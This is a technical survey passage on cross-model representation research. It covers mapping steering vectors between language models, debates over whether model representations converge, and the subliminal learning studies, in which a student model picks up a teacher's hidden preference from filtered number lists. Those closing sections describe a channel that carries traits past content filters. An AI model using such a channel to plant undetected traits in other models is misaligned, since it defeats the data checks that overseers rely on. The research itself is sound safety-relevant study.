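They gave the source model the same questions with two prompts, one asking for reasoning and one for only the final answer, and averaged the difference in activations. To map this vector, they found the $k$ leading directions of each model's activations by singular value decomposition and fitted a small $k \times k$ matrix $W$ between them. With these directions as the columns of $V_S$ and $V_T$, the mapped vector is

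$$\tilde v = v\,V_S\,W\,V_T^\top$$

They scaled it to a fixed length and added it at every layer while the target model answered the prompt that asked for only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems the target solved.

| Source | Target | Answer-only prompt | Same prompt with mapped vector | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
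| OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Gemma 2 9B | 3.0 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | 3.0 | 43.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | OLMo-2-7B | 10.0 | 51.6 | 53.8 |

The last three rows cross from one family to another, and the larger Qwen model worked as well as a source as the smaller Gemma model did. However, Gemma 2 9B could already solve two thirds of the problems when prompted to reason step by step. The vector made it reason without that prompt, and Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the method to prompting. Gemma 2 2B gained little from either the prompt or the vector.

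The last column shows what the target can do, but not with a native steering vector, and there is no random-vector control. A control matters here because the answer-only prompt limits the models' performance so much that any disturbance that made a model ignore the prompt and write out its working could raise its score.

One of their own results shows how large this problem might be. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, a vector from Gemma 2 2B raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 21.0% to 74.3%. The best settings they list for this test have $k = 1$, which makes $V_S$ and $V_T$ single columns and $W$ one number, so the formula always gives a multiple of $V_T$, whatever the source vector was. After scaling to a fixed length, the source can only have determined whether to add or subtract the target's own leading direction at each layer. The score therefore rose by 53 points with almost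 no information from the source model. Most of the other tests used larger values of $k$, so this doesn't explain all the results, but it shows that a large gain alone doesn't prove transfer.

When $k$ was too large, the map picked up accidental features of the examples. In some runs with $k$ at 256 or 512, Qwen1.5-14B reasoned step by step in Chinese, although the question was in English.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried to transfer what a model learns after pretraining, within several model families. They used the difference between a base model and its post-trained version as the vector. Applying the vector from Qwen3-4B to the base version of Qwen3-14B raised the larger model's score on a set of mathematics exams from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the post-trained 14B model. That model is a weak baseline, since the post-trained 4B model scored higher, at 75.6%. The test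 limited answers to 4,096 tokens and left out the chat format, which may have hurt the post-trained models. In Gemma 3, the same method raised the 12B model's score only from 33.1% to 33.7%, while its post-trained version scored 76.7%.

### Borrowing a teacher's activation for each question

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues also worked across families, but they did not move a reusable vector. For each question, they blended a newly translated teacher activation into the student's own:

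$$h = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{student}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{translated}}$$

The translated activation may therefore contain a hint about that answer. On GSM8K, the best blend was nearly always the weakest one tested, $\alpha = 0.25$. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 or above, the method corrected no answers, so the translated activation could not replace the student's own. Each student's results also varied by task. The method corrected up to 50.0% of Phi-3-mini's errors on TruthfulQA and up to 23.7% on GSM8K. For Llama 3.2-1B, it corrected up to 16.7% on TruthfulQA and up to 40.5% on GSM8K.

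The experiment did not test how many answers a random activation would correct, so we can't say how many of the corrections came from the teacher.

ExpertSteer, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, also takes its steering signal from another model. According to Armstrong and colleagues, it aligns the two models with an autoencoder, which can represent nonlinear relationships, and extracts the signal with recursive feature machines.

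### Fitting the map on relevant text

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, by an overlapping team, includes the controls that these studies lack. Armstrong and colleagues used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they fitted maps from one model's last-token activations to the other's.

Most of their tests use a direction to read a model's activations. One direction separates correct from incorrect answers. They found it in the source model using 50 labelled questions, mapped it to the target model and used it to choose among possible answers. Another direction separates positive from negative film reviews. The first two columns below show recovery, where 100% means the mapped direction improved answers as much as the target's own. The last column shows accuracy on reviews, where the target's own direction averaged 89.5%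 and guessing would give 50%.

| Text used to fit the map | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| General questions and unlabelled text from the task | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar text from other datasets | 82% | 73% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K only | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| General questions, random source direction | −3% | −149% | 47.5% |

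A negative recovery means that answers chosen using the direction were worse than those the target chose without it. The general questions included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers. The direction was used to judge a question followed by an answer, so the map needed examples of that kind.

The mathematics of ridge regression explains why. Suppose the two models correspond exactly, $Y = XA$, on the texts used to fit the map. With both sets of activations centred, the mapped direction is

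$$vM = v\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X\, A$$

If the source activations vary by an amount $s$ along some direction, the map multiplies the part of $v$ along that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $v = (3, 4)$, with a variation of 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The map then acts on $v$ as if it were (2.97, 2), which points in a different direction. If the activations don't vary along an axis, the part of $v$ along that axis disappears. Armstrong and colleagues use "coverage" for the fraction of the vector's length that survives this step, which is 72% in the example. Across thousands of runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA.

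This also accounts for the failure in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, where maps fitted on one kind of question did not work on another. The same happened with the 11 models, where maps fitted on one subject had an average $R^2$ of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, so the earlier maps seem to have failed because they had no data about the other subjects, not because the models keep the subjects in incompatible spaces.

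Their only steering test was on the tendency to refuse requests. Directions mapped from another model worked as well as the target model's own, both within and across model families, once the text used to fit the mapping covered similar requests. Random directions had almost no effect. This is the clearest evidence here that a steering vector can be transferred between separately trained models, though it concerns only one behaviour.

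Mapping a direction can also save labelling work. When the map was fitted partly on ten unlabelled reviews, the mapped review direction was about 9 points more accurate than one built in the target model from ten labelled reviews. On ARC, the mapped direction did about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions.

Success at reading a trait may not carry over to steering it. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions within each model and found that the best at detecting a concept were not the best at steering it. The mapping method also matters. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* found no penalty for crossing families, but *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports a large one for its own method. With that method, a vector from Llama 3.2-1B scored 87% or more in two larger Llama models but under 20% in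 three Qwen models. A rival method scored 77% in the largest of those Qwen models, so the difference between families can't fully explain the low scores.

### Features of sparse autoencoders

To make a steering vector, a researcher has to choose a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of features from a model's activations. It approximates each activation as a sum

$$h \approx b + \sum_j c_j d_j$$

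in which only a few of the strengths $c_j$ are above zero. The vector $d_j$ belongs to feature $j$, and adding it to an activation steers the model towards that feature. A linear map can carry $d_j$ to another model like any other steering vector.

Researchers commonly check whether two models share a feature in one of two ways. One is to run the same text through both models and see whether a feature in each becomes active at the same places. The other is to map the feature vectors into one space and compare their directions. Lan and colleagues (2025) paired features by their activity and, according to Armstrong and colleagues, found that the same kinds of feature recur across models. A crosscoder avoids matching because it is a single autoencoder trained on both models at once, which gives each feature a vector in each model.

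Bello and colleagues compared feature vectors directly to support their hypothesis, but the comparison doesn't show what they conclude from it. They took one 16,384-feature autoencoder for each of the two Gemma models and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's feature vectors to the 2B model's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which they considered small.

Two unrelated sets of vectors would give nearly the same number. The feature vectors in these autoencoders have length 1, so the squared norm of the 2B model's whole set is 16,384. The 9B vectors have 3,584 entries, which lets least squares fit about 3,584/16,384 of any unrelated set by chance. The expected error is

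$$\sqrt{16{,}384 - 3{,}584} \approx 113$$

The test was very unlikely to detect a relationship because it paired the features by number. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 100 in one has no particular connection with feature 100 in the other. Bello and colleagues report a much larger error for random matrices, but they don't say whether they scaled these to the same size.

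Their steering experiment with features is more promising. They fitted a map directly from the 2B model's feature strengths to the 9B model's activations, which gives every feature a vector in the larger model. For features that make a model write in capital letters, mention dogs or write in French, these vectors steered the 9B model more effectively than vectors mapped from the 2B model's activations. Again, they compared the two kinds of mapped vector with each other and not with random vectors.

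Shared features are harder to establish than these methods suggest, because the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only those weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between autoencoders.

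One possible reason is that the same activations can be divided into features in several ways. One autoencoder may have a single feature for dogs, while another has separate features for puppies and guide dogs. A feature with no match in a second model may therefore result from the autoencoder's random initialization rather than a difference between the models. The overlap between two autoencoders trained on the same model is the natural upper limit for such comparisons. If 30% of their features match, a 25% match between two different models would mean the models are very similar.

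## Whether language models are converging on the same representations

A steering vector mapped from one model to another works only if the two models represent the trait in similar ways. If models become more alike as they improve, such transfers should get easier. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

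### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared how 78 image models represented 1,000 photographs of places. The models were also tested on 19 classification tasks, and those that did well on more of the tasks were more alike in which photographs they represented as similar. Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities between its representations of the captions matched the similarities between an image model's representations of the pictures.

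Huh and colleagues expected scale to make models' representations converge for three reasons. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well for all of them, so models have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

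They also proved a result for an idealized world of separate events. Suppose a model learns to tell events that occur close together from events paired at random. At its optimum, the dot product of its vectors for events $a$ and $b$ is

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. The fraction is 8 if the events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict. It has the same value whether the model sees the events as pictures or as text, so both models learn the same similarities. The proof requires that neither pictures nor text lose any information about the events, which is not true of real captions. In line with this, Huh and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions increased the agreement.

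### Neighbour overlap and kernel alignment

Their main score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, looks at which items each model places closest together. For each of $n$ items, it takes the $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$, and averages the share they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose each model represents five texts by a single number, and $k$ is 1.

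| Text about | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0 | bread | 18 | bread |
| bread | 1 | soup | 19 | soup |
| cars | 10 | buses | 0 | buses |
| buses | 11 | cars | 1 | cars |
| ships | 20 | buses | 10 | soup |

The models have four of the five neighbours in common, so the overlap is 0.8. The overlap between two unrelated models would be $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.25 here.

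Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the similarities, including those between distant items. It subtracts each model's average activation, computes the dot product of every pair of items in model A, $K_{ij}$, and in model B, $L_{ij}$, and compares the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if one model's activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. When each model represents a text with one number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of positions, which is 0.34 in the example. If soup and bread move to 20 and 21 in model B, the nearest neighbour of ships becomes buses, and the overlap rises to its maximum of 1. CKA rises only to 0.39, because the food texts are still at opposite ends of the two lists.

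Huh and colleagues compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in language and image models and found an average overlap of at most 0.16. With about a thousand items, unrelated models would score about 0.01. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They chose neighbour overlap after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same kind.

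### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

Larger models can also get higher scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

One is width. If two sets of activations are unrelated, their CKA is still above zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average as

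$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of dimensions along which the activations vary. With 1,024 items, two layers with 50 effective dimensions each score about 0.05 by chance, and two layers with 400 each score about 0.39. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on $k$ and $n$, so it is the same for every model.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

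Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They recomputed the best match over all layers, repeated this many times and took the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

where $s$ is the score with the correct captions. They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement. They named this weaker claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

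### Calibrating the best layer

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration can remove a real trend. When the calibration takes the best match over all layers of shuffled data, its threshold $\tau$ depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, but the best real match may come from other layers. For example, if a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35, the calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31. The larger model then appears less aligned despite its higher original score.

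Shi and colleagues measured this effect in four model families. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with image models, where 1 means the score always rises with size.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The trend also held for a version of CKA with a chance level of zero, even when they used the best match over all layers. The loss of the trend that Gröger and colleagues saw may therefore come from their calibration method, and the question of global convergence is open again.

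The reply does not show that global convergence is happening, though. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, the measure whose trend had survived calibration.

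### Shared neighbours with different distances

CKA includes distant items and compares the sizes of similarities, while neighbour overlap only compares which items are closest. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all items. Two models' trees can share links even if the lengths of those links differ.

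The overlap between the trees of language and image models rose with ability, as neighbour overlap did, and this trend remained after calibration. When You and colleagues gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed, both scores fell. Less than 6% of either score remained when a length difference of about 1% reduced a link's weight to 37%. Such a strict rule would lower almost any score, but the rise with ability also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items belong together, both nearby and across the whole collection, and much less on the distances between items.

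The evidence for the whole collection is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap is mostly another measure of neighbour overlap. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that two models' trees share.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why models would agree on neighbours but not on distances. They suppose that each item has a few attributes, which are the same for every model, and that a model represents the item by adding up a vector for each attribute. Models differ in these vectors and in how strongly they weight each attribute. A text about a puppy and one about a guide dog share several attributes, so they are close in any good model, but the exact distance depends on the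 weights. In support of this, the features that sparse autoencoders extracted from different models often agreed better than the original activations.

This account is less favourable to transfer than the hypothesis of Bello and colleagues, in which each feature has the same strength in both models for every text. A linear map can correct a feature that is always twice as strong in one model, if it can separate that feature from the others. If the ratio changes from text to text, no single linear map fits exactly. Bangachev and colleagues also found that models represent rare words less similarly than common ones, probably because the models learned the rare words from fewer examples. Traits that rarely appear in the training data may also be represented less similarly.

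Even agreement on neighbours depends on how fine the distinctions are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes cases in which a larger collection gives both the image model and the language model a better match, but no longer the same one. When Shi and colleagues increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 images while still counting ten neighbours, the typical overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. As a multiple of the chance level, however, it rose from about 2 to 14. The overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly changed as the collection grew, so these copies agree on fine distinctions too.

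### Agreement between language models

Most of this evidence compares language models with image models. For moving a trait between two language models, their similarity to each other matters more. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 text models by correlating the distances between sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. Some of this drop is natural, because small errors can reorder distances that are nearly equal. The drop also doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who asked which kind of agreement grows with ability, not which is higher.

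Some of the agreement between models has little to do with meaning. On sentences like "The president advised the doctor," the models agreed almost as well when one of them read a version with the roles swapped as when both read the same sentence. Changing a negation lowered the correlation much more, from 0.43 to 0.18. On lists of invented words, the correlation was still 0.31.

#### The score of untrained models

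The most serious problem for these scores is that they can be higher for untrained models than for trained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran 800 reasoning problems through 14 language models and through untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

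One likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to texts that share many words. The shuffling control doesn't remove this effect, because it breaks the link between the two models' activations for the same text and so only tests whether the models have anything in common, including the text itself. Even a high calibrated score therefore isn't enough to show that two models learned the same thing.

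The models may still have learned something in common, even though their similarity score is lower after training. Training may replace a similarity based on wording with one based on meaning, where the models agree less closely. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) supports this. It compares models that each learned a single language, so shared words can explain little of their agreement. Their average CKA rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

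#### Reading the question and deciding the answer

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process questions in similar ways but compute the answers differently. If so, a map between early layers would transfer what a question is about, but traits that depend on later computation would be harder to transfer.

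However, the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, and other studies found good agreement in late layers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared models by how their activations affect their output. For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow estimated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to write that word. They then compared the arrangement of these directions across 23 language models from five families, using a form of CKA corrected for chance. Between models from different families, the score rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

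Training contributed to this score, which was 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow gave the inner layers random weights but kept each model's trained output matrix. By this measure, models became more alike with size only up to about a billion parameters.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) also finds the best agreement at the end of the network. After a rotation, the final-layer activations of five models could be matched to another model's activations for the same text with 0.91 to 0.93 accuracy. The method failed in middle layers and on mathematical notation.

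These studies may have conflicting results because they measure different things. The word directions describe how a layer can influence the output, while Usama and Chang's activations describe what each model is about to do with a particular question. Two models may give the word "Paris" a similar place among other words and still reach different answers. Usama and Chang's evidence on this point is limited, because a classifier trained on one model's activations was 66% accurate at predicting whether another model was right, and always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate.

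### From convergence to easier transfer

Huh and colleagues argue that if two representations are aligned, a simple function should translate one into the other and be easy to find. A high alignment score doesn't guarantee this. In the example with five texts, each text had the same nearest neighbour in both models after soup and bread moved, but the best linear map from A to B explains only 39% of the variation in B.

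A low score doesn't rule out a good map, either. Suppose model A's activations vary equally along 100 axes, and model B's are identical except that one axis is ten times as long. A linear map can undo this exactly, but CKA is only

$$\frac{100 + 99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 99}} \approx 0.20$$

because the stretched axis dominates model B's similarities.

A CKA close to 1 means that a rotation and rescaling would nearly match the two models' activations on the tested texts, but researchers still have to fit the rotation. Murphy and Brostow fitted one using 6,000 shared words, and it reproduced 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. Armstrong and colleagues found that how well a map works also depends on the text used to fit it, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the models have failed to converge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that measured alignment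 may partly be spurious correlation and calls for task-based analysis. Transferring a trait and checking the second model's behaviour is one such test, and it gives a developer more information than either score.

Convergence would help most with transfers that map activations from one model to another. Steering vectors, stitched layers and translated embeddings all need such a map, and the more alike the two models are, the simpler the map can be and the less data it should need. Convergence could also help with adapters, because GRAFT uses a linear map to translate the activations that an adapter reads. But the new model still needs a suitable layer for every part of the adapter.

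Averaging two models' weights remains difficult even if their activations match perfectly up to a rotation. The two-unit network and its swapped copy have a CKA of 1, since swapping the units only reorders the activations, yet averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs zero. Knowing how the activations correspond could help align the weights before averaging, but many different sets of weights can produce the same activations, and matrices of different shapes still can't be averaged.

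Convergence doesn't change the tokenizers either, so distillation on token probabilities would still need the same alignment and translation. A developer could also train the student to match the teacher's activations, as Minixhofer and colleagues sometimes did, and similar representations might make that easier. Training on generated text doesn't require similar representations.

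## Passing a preference through lists of numbers

A student model can learn a trait from any teacher's text, as long as the trait shows in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026) describes a case in which the trait doesn't show, where student models acquired a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. Sharing a base model did seem to matter here, because the preference passed between copies of one base model but not between models with different bases.

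### The number-list experiment

Researchers give a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) stating that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers. For example, they give it 796, 689 and 494 and ask for up to ten more numbers of at most three digits. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the owl prompt. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these requests and answers, it names the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

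Fine-tuning on numbers could change a model's favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference, so researchers also train a control student on lists from a teacher without the prompt. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with cats and Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

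Cloud and colleagues saw the effect with computer code and written reasoning as well as numbers, and with teachers that had acquired the preference through fine-tuning. The lists don't seem to contain a message that a model can simply read. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that models with hundreds or thousands of these lists in their prompt could not identify the animal. Training on the lists also failed with some models. For example, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Owls* that the owl preference did not pass between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

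### The shared-initialization argument

Cloud and colleagues explained the role of the common base with a theorem about small weight changes. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights $\theta$, and that a small update $\Delta$ turns the base model into the teacher. Let $f(\theta)$ be the model's output for some input, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of this output with respect to the weights. For a small update,

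$$f(\theta + \Delta) \approx f(\theta) + J\Delta$$

The student still has the weights $\theta$ and learns to imitate the teacher's output. With half the squared difference as the loss, the gradient is $-J^\top J\Delta$, so one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$s = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's update is

$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

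A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's update, whatever the input. If that update was a gradient step that made the teacher more likely to praise owls, imitating the teacher on numbers either makes the student more likely to praise owls too or leaves that likelihood unchanged.

For example, suppose a model with two weights computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its weights start at (1, 1), and the teacher's update is (0.2, −0.1). For the input (1, 3), the student outputs 4 and the teacher 3.9. Imitation moves the student's weights in the direction −0.1 × (1, 3) = (−0.1, −0.3), whose inner product with the teacher's update is −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01. The student's first weight moves away from the teacher's, but the inner product is positive, so the step as a whole is aligned with the update. For the input (1, 2), both models output 3, so imitation doesn't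 change the student's weights.

A student trained on number lists learns from sampled tokens instead of exact outputs, but on average the result is the same. The variance of the changes that $\Delta$ makes to the logits, weighted by the next-token probabilities, replaces the squared length, and it is also never negative.

The argument lapses when the student starts from other weights $\varphi$, with derivatives $J'$. The difference between the two outputs then includes the difference between the two base models, and the inner product becomes

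$$\Delta \cdot s = \eta\, (J'\Delta)\cdot\big(f(\theta) - f(\varphi)\big) + \eta\, (J'\Delta)\cdot(J\Delta)$$

The first term comes from every difference between the two base models on this input. It can have either sign and is often much larger than the effect of a small update. The second term is a product of two different vectors instead of a square, so it can also be negative. If the student in the example starts at (1, 0), it outputs 1 for the input (1, 3) and has to raise its output by 2.9. Its step is in the direction (2.9, 8.7), whose inner product with the teacher's update is −0.29.

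The two models don't need identical weights. A copy of the base model with its hidden units reordered would also acquire the preference, because reordering the units doesn't change how training affects them. The theorem doesn't guarantee transfer between models trained from different random seeds, but later experiments did find some.

The theorem also covers only one small training step, whereas real students take hundreds or thousands. It also assumes that a weight update created the teacher, but the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

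### Learning digits from unrelated outputs

Cloud and colleagues also tested the argument on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that don't correspond to any digit. The teacher is trained to classify digits with a loss that ignores the auxiliary outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and is trained only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards it can classify digits, even though its training used no images of digits and none of the digit outputs.

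Kitkana and Arora repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

All thirteen outputs are computed from the same last hidden layer, so when learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers, the auxiliary outputs change too. By matching the auxiliary outputs, the student reproduces part of the change in the hidden layers. The student's digit outputs can use this change because they have the same random weights that the teacher's digit outputs started with. Li and colleagues checked this in a network with one hidden layer by limiting which weights a student could change.

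| Student | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Same start, all weights trained | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the shared layers trained | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output weights trained | 8.4% |
| Different start, all weights trained | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

#### The kernel account

Li and colleagues also derived how a step on one noise image changes the student's digit logits $z$ for a real digit. If the teacher took a single step on that digit, the change is approximately

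$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^\top \nabla \ell, \qquad M = W_z K W_h^\top$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit logits, $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate, and $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the weights of the digit and auxiliary outputs. The kernel $K$ measures how much a weight change that alters the last hidden layer for the noise image also alters it for the digit. For any vector $u$, $u^\top M M^\top u = \lVert M^\top u\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the logits never move against the direction that lowers the loss. This is the same squared norm as before, written in terms of the outputs instead of the weights.

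The formula also predicts that more auxiliary outputs should transmit more, because their number limits the rank of $M$. In the experiments, accuracy rose steeply as the number of auxiliary outputs grew from one to about five or ten, then levelled off. *zroe1's Shortform* describes a similar pattern in the student's weights, where the number of clearly learned directions roughly equalled the number of auxiliary outputs. The formula further predicts that training images which leave $K$ close to zero transmit nothing. Images of one constant value did badly, and random noise worked better than real digits, perhaps because noise affects more of the hidden layer.

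Over many steps the formula gains two more terms, one because the weights drift and one because the teacher also learned from other images. Li and colleagues treat these terms as noise that averages out while the square accumulates. Kitkana and Arora's measurements support this. At every step they compared the gradient for imitating the auxiliary outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The cosine similarity averaged only 0.0075 but was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed the aligned part from each update, the students still matched the auxiliary outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, so this small but persistent alignment was responsible for nearly all the transfer.

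### A steering vector in teacher and student

The digit experiment doesn't explain how a system prompt can have the same effect as a weight update. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the prompt acts like a steering vector. The teacher's vector is the model's average activation under the trait prompt minus its average under a neutral prompt. The student's vector is the average change in its activations from before to after fine-tuning, measured under a neutral prompt both times. During training on the numbers, the student's vector turns towards the teacher's. For students trained on neutral numbers, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stays around 0.1.

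Four interventions on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B tested whether these vectors cause the transfer.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while the prompted teacher writes numbers | Students acquire almost no preference |
| Steer the teacher with its vector and leave out the trait prompt | Students acquire the preference |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The model names the animal more often |
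| Undo the student's shift along its vector | More than half of the preference disappears |

On this account, a vector for owls makes the model mention owls and also slightly changes which numbers it prefers, in a way that has nothing to do with owls. The filter removes the mentions of owls but leaves the changed preferences among numbers. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of owls. This account also brings prompted teachers closer to the case the theorem covers, because adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias weights.

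Blank and colleagues also explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire a stronger preference when the teacher's vector was better at steering the original Qwen model (rank correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals for which steering never worked, including frogs and giraffes, did not transfer. Students learned even random vectors from teachers steered with them, but such vectors produce no recognizable trait.

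To explain why transfer failed between different base models, they tested whether a trait vector helps one model predict another's text. They added OLMo's own vector for a trait to its activations and measured its loss on numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait prompt. The loss rose. Training reduces loss, so training OLMo on Qwen's numbers should not push it toward that vector or install the trait. The vectors did lower the loss when the text came from the same model or from another OLMo model in the same family.

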